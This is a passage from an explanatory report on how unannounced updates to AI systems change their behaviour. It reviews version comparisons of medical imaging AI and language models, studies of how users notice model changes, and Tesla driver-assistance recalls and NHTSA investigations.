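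The older comparison by Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, shows that a new version can also need a lower threshold. It used 12,890 X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka, a third of them from people with tuberculosis. To catch 90% of cases, CAD4TB needed a threshold of 62 in version 6 and 50 in version 7. A programme that moved to version 7 and kept the threshold at 62 would miss more patients.

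However, it would not miss many more patients. Version 7 caught 88.2% of cases at a threshold of 58, which suggests it would catch about 87% at 62. Out of 1,000 patients with tuberculosis, the programme would miss roughly 130, compared with 101 before. The drop in false alarms would be much larger, from 386 per 1,000 people without tuberculosis to fewer than 240. The new version separates the two groups more widely than the old one did. The median score of people without the disease dropped from 53 to 10, while that of patients rose from 81 to 97, so moving the threshold a few points affects relatively few people.

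The update from qXR 2 to qXR 3 barely changed the scoring scale. The threshold for 90% sensitivity went from 61 to 60, and specificity at that sensitivity rose from 66.8% to 74.2%. A programme that installed qXR 3 without knowing it could simply have saved some laboratory tests.

These versions of CAD4TB and qXR are at least four years old, so the numbers are weak evidence of how the companies' current products perform. Still, nobody could have predicted from the words "new version, higher accuracy" which of the three products would overload a laboratory with tests, which would miss a few more patients and which would do neither.

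Programmes can reasonably choose different trade-offs between saving tests and missing cases. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, describe a project in the Philippines where raising the qXR threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of laboratory tests saved from 25% to 42%, but also increased the share of cases missed from 4% to 10%. They call a threshold a policy for allocating clinical resources. An unannounced update can change that policy without anyone at the programme deciding to change it.

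### Updates that look harmless

Some comparisons found nothing alarming. Kuwabara, Ikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Comparison of Two Versions of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence System*, tested software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. The new version adds a step meant to remove false marks. On 404 scans from seven institutions, false marks fell 24%, from 1.16 to 0.88 per scan. The new version found 230 of the 245 aneurysms, one fewer than the old version.

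The loss of a single aneurysm is a net figure. Kuwabara and colleagues give a confidence interval of −3.1 to +2.1 percentage points for the difference, which is about what four losses and three gains would produce. Compatibility would then be near 98%, as for the screen-detected cancers in Norway. Three of the authors work for the company that makes the software, and about half of the scans contained an aneurysm, whereas 2% to 6% of adults have one. The result could still be right, but an independent test on ordinary screening scans would be stronger evidence.

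More than half of the reduction in false marks came from one vessel, the internal carotid artery, where the old version had put 47% of its false marks. A mark there is now more likely to be real, so a radiologist's habit of dismissing marks on that artery, learned from the old version, would suit the new one less well.

Two smaller examples are consistent with this. A summary on a health management site, *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, describes a study by Taib and colleagues that ran two versions of Lunit's mammography software on 600 test cases from the UK scheme for checking human readers. AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.94, which was not a statistically significant difference, and specificity rose from 87.4% to 88.2%. *Evaluating the Impact of Sex-Specific Artificial Intelligence on Bone Metastasis Detection* reports that a new version of a bone-scan reader raised sensitivity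 by 4.7 percentage points to 85.8% and specificity by 1.7 points to 81.3%. These figures are averages, and the Norwegian interval cancers show that an unchanged average can hide large changes in individual results.

### Retraining a diabetes model again and again

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, followed one model through a series of updates instead of comparing two releases. The model predicts whether a young person with type 1 diabetes is about to have a high-risk week, meaning one with more than three episodes in which blood glucose stays above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours. The data came from the glucose monitors of 496 people under 20 in the United States. The researchers divided the records into six batches by date, retrained the model as each batch came in, and tested successive versions on a fixed group of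 patients and on the next batch.

Up to 7% of the weekly predictions changed from one version to the next. This flip rate includes predictions that went from wrong to right, so wherever some predictions improved, the share that went from right to wrong must be smaller. The researchers also counted the patients for whom more than a fifth of predictions flipped over the whole series.

| Group | Share with unstable predictions | Comparison group | Share with unstable predictions |
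|---|---|---|---|
| Older children | 4.2% | Younger children | 1.3% |
| Lower household income | 5.4% | Higher household income | 3.6% |
| Carers with less education | 5.1% | Carers with more education | 4.4% |
| Girls | 5.2% | Boys | 4.2% |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that instability affects already vulnerable patients more, but their data support this only weakly. The study had fewer than 500 participants, so one percentage point in a group of average size is two or three children, and only the age difference looks large enough to take seriously without more data. A more modest but useful finding is that differences of this kind did not always show up in overall accuracy, so a developer who tracks only AUC could miss them.

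The model was also weak, with an average AUC of about 0.65 when the researchers retrained it on all past data and 0.61 when they used only the latest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A flip between two unreliable predictions harms a family less than a flip in a model they had good reason to trust.

Leaving the model alone was no safer. Without updates, average AUC was between 0.59 and 0.62, and the share of high-risk weeks caught differed by 21 percentage points between boys and girls. Retraining on all past data narrowed that gap to 16 points. In the averages Bilionis and colleagues report, retraining on the latest batch alone gave the smallest gap between boys and girls, at 13 points, even though they write that this method consistently widened the gaps between groups.

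### When the scanner changes and the AI does not

Updating a scanner's software can change the data that a medical AI receives. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (Cai, Golatta et al., 2025) compared measurements from 385 patients whom physicians had examined with both the original and the updated software of one ultrasound machine. The machine used elastography, which estimates how stiff a breast lump is from the speed at which a wave passes through it. For the same lumps, the average speed in the first measurement was 2.95 metres per second with the original software and 4.80 with the update.

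The researchers trained several kinds of model to recognise cancer, using only the original software's measurements of 1,288 other patients. They then gave each model both sets of measurements from the 385 patients.

| Type of model | AUC, original imaging software | AUC, updated imaging software |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.872 | 0.934 |
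| Adaptive regression splines | 0.894 | 0.847 |

Two of the models did better on data from the new imaging software, even though they had not been trained on it. The new software shows very stiff and very small lesions more clearly, and those two models evidently benefited from the added contrast. The third did worse on the same measurements, though the evidence is not strong (p = 0.045). A hospital that upgraded this machine couldn't have predicted the effect on its AI from the upgrade alone. AUC also doesn't capture the whole effect, because when the main input rises by 60%, predicted risks probably shift too, and a hospital using a fixed threshold would then send a different number of women for biopsy.

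Researchers ran one unchanged version of a commercial AI on about 56,000 examinations from a Scottish breast screening service, dating from 2016 to 2019. During those years the service upgraded the software on four of its five mammography machines, each on a different date. The AI would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women each month on images from before the upgrade, and between 24% and 39% on images from after it. The human first reader's recall rate stayed below 10% throughout.

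The women screened before and after the upgrades were different, so this comparison is weaker than the one with the 385 patients. But the jump came at each machine's own upgrade date, which a change in the women is unlikely to explain. The AI's maker eventually set separate thresholds for images from the old software (0.27) and the new (0.43). No patients were harmed, because the AI was not used in their care, but recalls would have roughly tripled at a service that relied on it.

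The conditions for a repeat are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covers 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, and found that image-processing versions and settings differed between sites and over time. The audit did not test any AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran at 12 NHS sites without influencing care, its inputs or scores had shifted enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed recalibrating.

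### Language models given the same cases twice

Studies comparing versions of language models on medical material tend to be small or to rely on exam questions, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The pilot study *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models* gave the same cervical cases to ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 and compared their advice with a reference answer. The older model agreed with the reference in 16 of 23 cases (69.6%) and the newer one in 15 (65.2%). The newer model agreed in one more case among precancerous lesions (9 of 11, up from 8) and two fewer among cancers (3 of 7, down from 5).

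Seven cancer cases are too few to establish this pattern, which would be worrying if it held up because the losses are in the more dangerous disease. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so running the older model a second time might have changed the answers in two cases without any change of model.

*Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* bears more directly on silent replacement. Its researchers gave four difficult cancer cases to the model named GPT-4o in August 2024 and to the model with the same name in August 2025. They asked for treatment recommendations and ran each case three times. The mean score for the recommendations rose from 0.5 to 0.88. A doctor who decided in 2024 that GPT-4o was not good enough for this work would have had an outdated opinion a year later, even though the name had not changed. The change here was an improvement, but the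 test again used very few cases, which the researchers had picked for their variety.

*The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* tested GPT-4 on 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024. With multiple-choice options, accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.7%, a net gain of 11 questions. The newer version probably also got a few questions wrong that the older one had got right, because an exact test gives the reported p-value of 0.027 if 16 answers went from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. Without options, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 81.7%. The p-value reported for that change, 1.00, must be a mistake, because a net gain of 26 questions out of 191 is too large to produce it.

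How well a user's sense of a model's strengths carries over to an updated version may depend on the supplier. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* compares accuracy by topic across generations. ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 did well on mostly the same topics, and the older model's results accounted for 91% of the variation in the newer one's. Between an early version of Google's Gemini and Gemini 2.5, the figure was 0.2%. A neurologist who knew which topics the early Gemini handled well would have known almost nothing about which topics to trust its successor on. Each comparison covered only a handful of topics, so both figures are rough, but the difference between them is large.

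Some studies cannot detect new errors because of how they choose their questions. *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* began with 1,041 questions, but its researchers tested three later models only on those that both GPT-4 and GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. The study could therefore show where the later models improved on GPT-4, but not whether they failed questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly.

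### How much weight paired comparisons can bear

Running both versions on the same stored cases rules out the most obvious alternative explanation for a difference in their results, that the patients changed. It is also cheaper than a trial and puts no one at risk.

To judge an update, readers need to know how many cases changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, as well as each version's totals. Larsen and colleagues reported both, so anyone can compute a compatibility score from their paper. Four counts for each group of patients are enough: cases right in both versions, right only in the old, right only in the new, and right in neither. Every study that runs two versions on the same cases already has these counts, but few publish them.

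The correct answers in an archive depend partly on what the old way of working found, and this affects how a new version is scored. In the Norwegian data, a woman with a slow-growing cancer that nobody found within two years counts as healthy, so a new version that detected it would be marked as raising a false alarm. In Ho Chi Minh City, few people whose X-rays looked normal to the radiologist gave sputum, so errors by either version on those X-rays mostly go undetected.

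The results may also not hold elsewhere. All the Norwegian mammograms came from one model of Siemens machine, and the Scottish case shows how much the machine can affect results. Thresholds are a particular concern. Codlin and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.480 using the same people on whom they then measured its performance, so a programme elsewhere should not expect it to give 90% sensitivity.

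An outside comparison can come out after a clinic has already started using the new version. Transpara 2.1 was available for clinical use in December 2024, and the Norwegian results appeared in January 2026. A clinic that installed the update at release would have used it for about a year before seeing the results.

Nearly all of these studies leave out the people who use the software. *AI in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) is a partial exception. It compared two versions of a fracture detector and also examined whether the AI's output led radiographers to change assessments that differed from it. Without such evidence, the Norwegian counts give only the outer limits of the update's effect. If radiologists ignored the score, the update would change nothing. If they recalled every woman with a score of 10 and nobody else, the new version would find 81 cancers that the old one would have missed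 and miss 35 that the old one would have found. The effect in a real clinic would fall between those limits, depending on how much its radiologists rely on the score and whether they notice that it has changed.

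## What drivers and clinicians notice when a system changes

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested their theory that a more accurate model can make its user do worse. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI named Marvin labels boxes as defective or not. The correct labels were random, so workers could not get better at judging the boxes. They could only learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as every blue square. For each box, they could accept Marvin's label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or compute the correct answer, which earned nothing.

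Halfway through the 150 boxes, Bansal and colleagues replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. For one group, the new Marvin still failed on the same kind of box. A second group got a compatible update, which failed on only some boxes of that kind, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. A third got an incompatible update, which failed on boxes Marvin used to get right. Compatible updates raised the workers' scores, but incompatible updates pushed scores below those of workers who had kept the old, less accurate Marvin. Scores levelled off again once workers had learned the new pattern of errors.

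The payoffs made this result likely. A worker who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn an average of 3.2 cents a box before the update and could earn 3.4 cents after it. The update was therefore worth at most 15 cents to her over the remaining 75 boxes, while accepting one wrong label cost 16 cents. Bansal and colleagues chose a heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes work. An incompatible update would do less damage if the penalty were lighter.

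Workers also saw the result after every box, so they could relearn during the game which kinds of boxes Marvin tended to get wrong. A physician who leaves a low-scoring patient until the afternoon may never find out that the old version would have scored that patient higher.

### A hidden swap with lay users

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can tell that a model has changed. Their 252 online participants used face recognition to identify people in portraits from the American Civil War. Each participant did eight searches, and the website randomly chose either a 2017 or a 2021 Microsoft model for each one. Participants then judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

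In 48.9% of cases, participants judged correctly whether the model had changed, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and in 62% of cases where it had not.

The old model returned an average of 378 results per search and the new one 20, and participants could see both counts when they compared the searches. However, the portrait usually changed as well, so participants could attribute the difference to the face. A physician has the same difficulty, because each new score usually belongs to a different patient. A commuter who drives the same road every day has a better chance of noticing a change in the system.

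Participants sensed which model was better, even though they couldn't tell when the model had changed. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the new model's accuracy at 34 and the old one's at 18. They also spent about 17 seconds less on each search with the new model.

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the better model barely improved people's results. Participants found 63% of the correct matches among the new model's results, compared with 56% for the old model, and were no better at avoiding false matches. But these percentages leave out matches the model failed to retrieve. In a separate test, the old model retrieved 54% of correct matches and the new one 76%. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that people would find about 30% of all matches with the old model and 48% with the new one. This suggests that a hidden update can help users considerably without their noticing.

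People may notice an update more easily if it changes something on the screen. In *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), online workers judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default, with advice from an AI that explained its reasoning. Halfway through, an update changed the explanations by different amounts for different groups, but every group received the same recommendations. Workers noticed the new explanations, but Wang and Yin found no reliable sign that these affected how often workers followed the advice. In the loan task, where workers had some prior knowledge, their stated trust rose or fell depending on how well the new explanations matched their existing beliefs. A supplier that surveys its users' trust after an update may therefore learn little about how much they rely on the new version.

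None of the studies of drivers or clinicians described below hid a real model swap from its participants, though others may have done so.

### Drivers after an over-the-air update

In *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, a University of Iowa dissertation, Kim examined what drivers learn from trying a new assistance system. Drivers who had experienced a collision warning and intervention system were more confident that they understood it, but they did not understand it better. Drivers who had experienced a system that helped control the car understood it better but were not necessarily more confident.

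One likely reason is how often each kind of system acts. A system that helps control the car acts throughout the drive, so a driver can learn a good deal about it even on a short trip. A collision warning may never sound on an ordinary trip, and a driver can easily take this as proof that it works. If so, a week of uneventful driving after an update to collision warning would make a driver more confident in the system without teaching them anything about how well it works.

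Kim also looked at how knowledge of a familiar system carries over to a new one. Drivers' understanding of the new system was associated with the features it shared with the old one, and they had difficulty where the two were inconsistent. This resembles the result with Marvin, although Kim measured understanding rather than mistakes on the road.

StatePoint's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology*, a syndicated article that presents Toyota's account, describes two driving simulator studies from Toyota's work with the University of Iowa. One assessed how well drivers understood over-the-air updates without any teaching, and the other measured how much teaching helped. According to the article, drivers are not always sure what new software involves or how to use it. It gives no figures, so it is unclear how much teaching helped. *ADAS Projects*, from Iowa's driving researchers, describes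 a third part of the project, in which participants return for several simulator drives and receive teaching at different points.

In Toyota's account, drivers don't necessarily need to be taught about a change to automatic emergency braking, because it requires no action from them. For other updates, they may need to know what the system does or what they are responsible for. This sensibly limits the number of lessons, but Kim found that experience of a collision system raised confidence without improving understanding. A driver who overestimates emergency braking might follow the car in front too closely, even though she never has to operate it.

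Carmakers also need a way to decide which updates are big enough to explain. *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2023) represents a driver assistance system as a network and measures how strongly its components are connected. It compares an adaptive cruise control system before and after an update, then adds the driver to the network. Connection strength changed as the system became more complex and when the driver was included. The paper suggests that carmakers could use such measurements to decide when drivers need teaching.

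This method should work best when an update adds a function or gives the driver a new task. It would probably miss an update that retrains the model that recognises lane markings, because the components and their connections would stay the same even though the car behaved differently on some roads. The example also does not show that drivers misunderstand the system more when its components and connections change more.

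Teaching drivers about an update also assumes that they know which features their car had before. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that many drivers misjudge their own vehicle's automation. *ADAS Projects* describes interviews and surveys in which some motorists who had been in crashes or near-crashes thought that forward collision warnings were part of adaptive cruise control. A driver who confuses the two could read an accurate notice about one and change how she uses the other.

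### How Tesla drivers respond to new releases

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022 for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Most had both Autopilot, which was meant for highways, and FSD Beta, unfinished software that extended automated driving to other roads. Forty-six described taking their eyes off the road, 21 driving with no hands on the wheel, and 15 letting their minds wander or falling asleep. Almost all of these accounts were about Autopilot.

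Drivers became complacent because Autopilot kept working. One had gone 44 miles without looking up. Another, citing almost three years of experience with Autopilot, thought it safe to look away for a couple of minutes on a straight road. Those years presumably covered many software versions, so only part of that experience was with the version then in the car. Carey's *Trust but Verify* reports a similar pattern from AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety research. Drivers' attention tended to drop after weeks of using driver assistance, although they also used it more when the highway demanded less of them.

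FSD Beta had nearly the opposite effect. Twenty-five drivers said it made driving more work, because they had to be ready for it to do something dangerous at any moment. On an 11-mile round trip, one driver counted 43 times when the system disengaged or the driver took over.

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) uses the same interviews to examine why people switch these systems off. Drivers took over when they expected a failure, when the car steered erratically or ran a red light, and in bad weather or on roads with poor markings. Some did so because a passenger was uncomfortable or because the car's behaviour embarrassed them in front of other road users. One driver tries each update on the same stretches of road and stops using it until the next update if it does something really bad there a few times. Others stop using a release that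 seems unsafe in their area.

This is an informal version of running old and new software on the same cases. It can catch a fault that shows up on most trips, but a few trips provide little evidence about rare failures or about other roads. It also means trying unproven software in traffic.

Nordhoff and De Winter list new releases as a reason drivers switched off FSD Beta but not as a reason they switched off Autopilot. The drivers were therefore testing updates to the system they already distrusted. A silent change to Autopilot would have reached drivers who were watching the road less closely and less inclined to test it.

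Drivers noticed when Autopilot began to brake hard for no reason, and some blamed Tesla's move from radar to cameras alone. One driver stopped using the system for about a month after the car suddenly slowed from 80 to about 40 miles an hour on an interstate and a car behind almost hit it. Drivers notice unneeded braking immediately, but if an update made the car fail to brake for some obstacle, a driver would have no sign of the problem until the car met that obstacle.

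These interviews are weak evidence of how common any of this is. The researchers recruited drivers through Tesla forums and social media, 91% of them were men, and Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta users partly for their high safety scores. Ordinary owners probably pay less attention to new releases.

### Clinicians when the advice turns wrong

Several experiments approximate a silent swap by giving clinicians wrong advice without warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes perhaps the closest, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

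| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, not to unaided readings, so the gaps reflect both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

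A simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals helps separate the two. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below what it was without AI. Correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, which must mean the odds unless fewer than one in ten unaided decisions were right. The review adds that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably prevent this. A deterioration score is hard to check at the bedside because the physician can't work out what it should be.

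Language models can mislead physicians in a similar way. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses significantly improved the results of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The improvement was much smaller when the model's responses were biased. If a supplier replaced a good model with a biased one, less experienced physicians could therefore lose the most.

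*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging results from a randomised trial. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from a model called AMIE. Cardiologists supervising the model usually caught such errors, and the combination made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it can't include hallucinations they failed to notice. Many of the errors were also easy to check, such as a heart scan finding that the scan report did not mention, whereas a clinician has no comparable way to check a risk score that is ten points too low.

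*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. An update that improves a model's test results may therefore not improve its users' decisions.

None of these experiments reproduces a silent replacement. Dratsch's radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions, while a physician may have used the old version of a risk score for months. That longer experience could make her slower to doubt the new version, or quicker to notice that its scores look odd. The researchers also chose which suggestions would be wrong. A real update would often introduce fewer errors, making them harder to notice, and those errors might all affect one kind of patient. The experiments do show that clinicians, including experienced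 ones, often follow wrong advice from a system they have come to trust.

### Whether a notice helps

Michael Crossen of Consumer Reports argues that owners need to understand what an update does and how it changes the car. Mohanty and colleagues cite design guidelines that also recommend telling users when a model's capabilities change. A user who isn't told can correct her understanding of the system only after the new version has surprised her.

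The opposing argument is that people ignore frequent notices, or read them and become needlessly suspicious. The first claim has some support, since only 11% of the drivers Mason and colleagues surveyed opened a link about driver assistance. Bansal and colleagues add that developers may update a model too often to retrain its expert users each time, and that they often cannot summarise how its errors have changed in terms people can understand.

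There is less evidence that notices cause needless distrust. In the Civil War experiment, participants who believed that the model had switched scrolled through about two more results but otherwise behaved much as before. They had nothing at stake, however, and no announcement had prompted their belief. The Tesla drivers who gave up on a release had generally seen it do something alarming, so they had reason to distrust it. However, the finding that participants reported a change in 62% of the cases where there was none suggests that people could easily blame a trivial update for ordinary variation.

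Telling people only that a model is new may not teach them much. Mohanty and colleagues followed ten regular users of a Civil War photo website for two weeks after it added a newer face recognition model. The users knew the model was new but not how it differed, and they could switch between the two. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. Their explanations of the difference conflicted. Some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time, and one thought the new model could read writing on the photographs.

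These users could at least run both versions on the same photograph. A Tesla driver can't make that comparison because the car doesn't let drivers go back to the earlier software. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2026) treats education as one way to promote appropriate use, and notes that researchers are also studying how the design of a car's displays and controls can improve understanding. A car could show a reminder the first time a driver uses a changed feature, so that people who borrow the car would see it as well as the owner.

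A notice seems most likely to help if it names a situation that the new version handles worse and tells the user what to do differently. None of these studies tested such a notice by giving it to some drivers or clinicians but not to others who received the same update, and counting the mistakes in each group.

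## Investigations of updated cars and aircraft

### One driver and one lane divider

In early April 2018, a Tesla owner who posts on Reddit as Beastpilot noticed that Autopilot on his Model X sometimes pulled left near a carpool exit on a Seattle freeway, as if the space between the diverging lanes were a lane. An update some weeks later seemed to fix this, according to *Dashcam Video Shows Tesla Steering Toward Lane Divider*, Slashdot's summary of his interview with Ars Technica. The pulling returned in October and stopped again after a few weeks. In March 2019 it happened a third time, in a Model 3 he had recently bought. Mayersen reports in *Tesla Autopilot is steering towards lane dividers again* that this car had passed the divider without trouble until it received version 2019.5.15.

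The owner says he reported the problem to Tesla several times and never got an answer. A Tesla spokesperson had said in MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015) that every update comes with release notes, but none of the reports on this case mentions a note about steering near dividers. He might not have seen even a clear note. *Watch Tesla Autopilot Head Toward Location of Fatal Model X Accident* (Stumpf, 2018) quotes his comment that another driver in the household may have installed the update. The failure can also appear days after installation. He said the update arrived on a Friday night and the car drove normally through the weekend and on Monday morning, then headed for the barrier at 60 mph on the way home.

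This is one witness's account, though he has video. Futurism's *Dangerous Autonomy* describes the 2019 footage, in which the car avoids the divider several times before he has to intervene. When a version fails only sometimes, it is harder to tell whether the next one fixed anything. If a version fails on one pass in ten, it has a 12% chance of getting through 20 commutes without a failure, but only about a 0.02% chance of getting through 80. The months without failures between episodes suggest a real change, although fresh lane paint or different light could also have caused the difference. His dates are also slightly inconsistent. The title of his March 2019 post says it followed six months without the problem, but the October episode falls within that period.

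Tesla could have settled the question by testing the old and new versions on the same divider, on the road or in simulation. According to Mayersen, the company would not tell reporters how often, if ever, it replays reported errors before releasing an update.

The case drew attention because, days before the first episode, another driver, Walter Huang, had died when Autopilot steered his Model X into a similar divider in Mountain View, California. Stumpf describes an owner who took a Model S with the latest update to the crash site and saw it veer towards the barrier, as it did again on each of the next two days. By then, Teslas had passed that spot on Autopilot about 85,000 times. That total must combine many software versions, so it is weak evidence about the version in Huang's car.

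### A release withdrawn overnight

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla released firmware 2021.36.5.2 to owners in its FSD Beta programme. By the next morning they were reporting false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with NHTSA, covers up to 11,704 cars and explains the fault in unusual detail.

One of the two chips in the car's computer can sleep at low power while the parked car monitors its surroundings (Sentry Mode) or waits for a command to move (Summon Standby). When a car with the new firmware woke from either state, the two chips could lose communication. The neural networks that process video on the chip that had been asleep then ran irregularly and assigned negative velocities to other vehicles, which presumably made traffic ahead seem to be approaching. The braking system responded as if a collision were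 coming. The networks may not have changed, since the fault was in the software around them.

Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release for cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to an earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a fix, which they tested overnight. They began sending it out on Monday morning and turned the safety features back on in cars that had installed it. By 29 October, all but 17 cars had the fix. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

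Some owners may therefore have driven for a day or so without automatic emergency braking. Tesla's chronology doesn't mention telling them, and the company planned to mail them letters on 28 December, two months after the fault was gone. The rollback also shows that Tesla can return a car to earlier software, which an owner can't do.

The evidence is much stronger than in the lane-divider case, because Tesla could produce the fault with one version but not with the next. All of the evidence comes from Tesla, but a carmaker has little reason to invent a defect.

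Tesla found the false braking quickly because drivers felt it, but they would not have felt the fault described in Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*. From version 2023.32.4, the network that detects a blinded camera ran for the cameras in the pillars between the doors only when FSD was switched on. A car using Autosteer without FSD could therefore fail to detect a blocked camera, although international rules require the system to alert the driver and not change lanes in that case. The fault remained in releases up to 2024.26.7. If the version numbers follow the calendar, as they appear to, it lasted about 11 months, whereas Tesla remedied the false braking less than two days after release.

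### The rolling stop

Tesla introduced the next recalled behaviour on purpose. From 20 October 2020, cars in the FSD Beta programme could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) gives seven conditions:

- The driver had the function enabled in the FSD Beta settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
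- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Lambert reports in *Tesla is hit by ‘safety recall’ of all Full Self-Driving Beta cars* that the rolling-stop feature went mostly unnoticed at first. Tesla met with NHTSA about it twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January, 15 months after the release, to recall 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no collisions, but this is mildly reassuring at best because the company did not say how many rolling stops its cars had made.

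The case is weaker evidence about silent replacement than it may seem. Lambert traces the function to the original release of FSD Beta, so users had no earlier version of it that always stopped. Tesla changed an established behaviour with the recall, when it removed the function, which some drivers had had in their cars for more than a year.

Tesla disclosed that change well. Tesla's web page *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* names the version that introduced the rolling stop, the version that would remove it and the month the new version would arrive. Tesla expected to start sending out the software in early February 2022 but planned to mail its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, on 28 March. A driver who relied on the letter could have found the car stopping fully at junctions for seven weeks before learning why.

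### Unexpected braking and the move away from radar

NHTSA spent more than four years investigating complaints that Teslas slowed suddenly with nothing ahead of them. Its *ODI Resume* (2026), the closing summary from the Office of Defects Investigation, covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. A car on adaptive cruise control or Autopilot typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the agency identified no collisions.

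Owners had sent NHTSA 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022, when the investigation opened. The table gives weekly averages based on these running totals and the agency's later yearly figures, assuming that both count the same kind of complaint. The third row covers the complaints left after subtracting the other rows from the agency's overall total of 1,182.

| Period | Complaints to NHTSA | Average per week |
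|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2021 | 99 | 11 or fewer in November and December |
| 1 January to 16 February 2022 | 215 | 32 |
| 17 February 2022 to the end of 2023 | about 801 | 8 |
| 2024 | 45 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 19 | 0.4 |
| 1 January to 29 June 2026 | 3 | 0.1 |

The loss of radar may explain part of the rise. Tesla began building these models without it for North America in May 2021, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" the move to cameras only. But the agency published no comparison of complaint rates for cars with and without radar. Complaints also coincided with publicity, including the October 2021 recall, the opening of the investigation and several media reports.

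The decline also has more than one possible explanation. In February and March 2022, Tesla released firmware 2022.4.5.1 and 2022.4.5.17 to reduce the unexpected braking, and the weekly average fell afterwards. But many other releases followed, the publicity faded, and some owners may have got used to the braking or stopped using cruise control. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little danger to drivers, but stated that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

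Tesla was fairly open with new-car buyers about the sensor change. Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021) reported that the company posted the news on its website for cars shipping that month. Customers who had already ordered received a notice through their Tesla accounts before delivery, according to Motor Authority's *Tesla ditches radar, moves to Tesla Vision*. The first camera-only cars had visible restrictions, such as a 75 mph limit on Autopilot and a longer minimum following distance.

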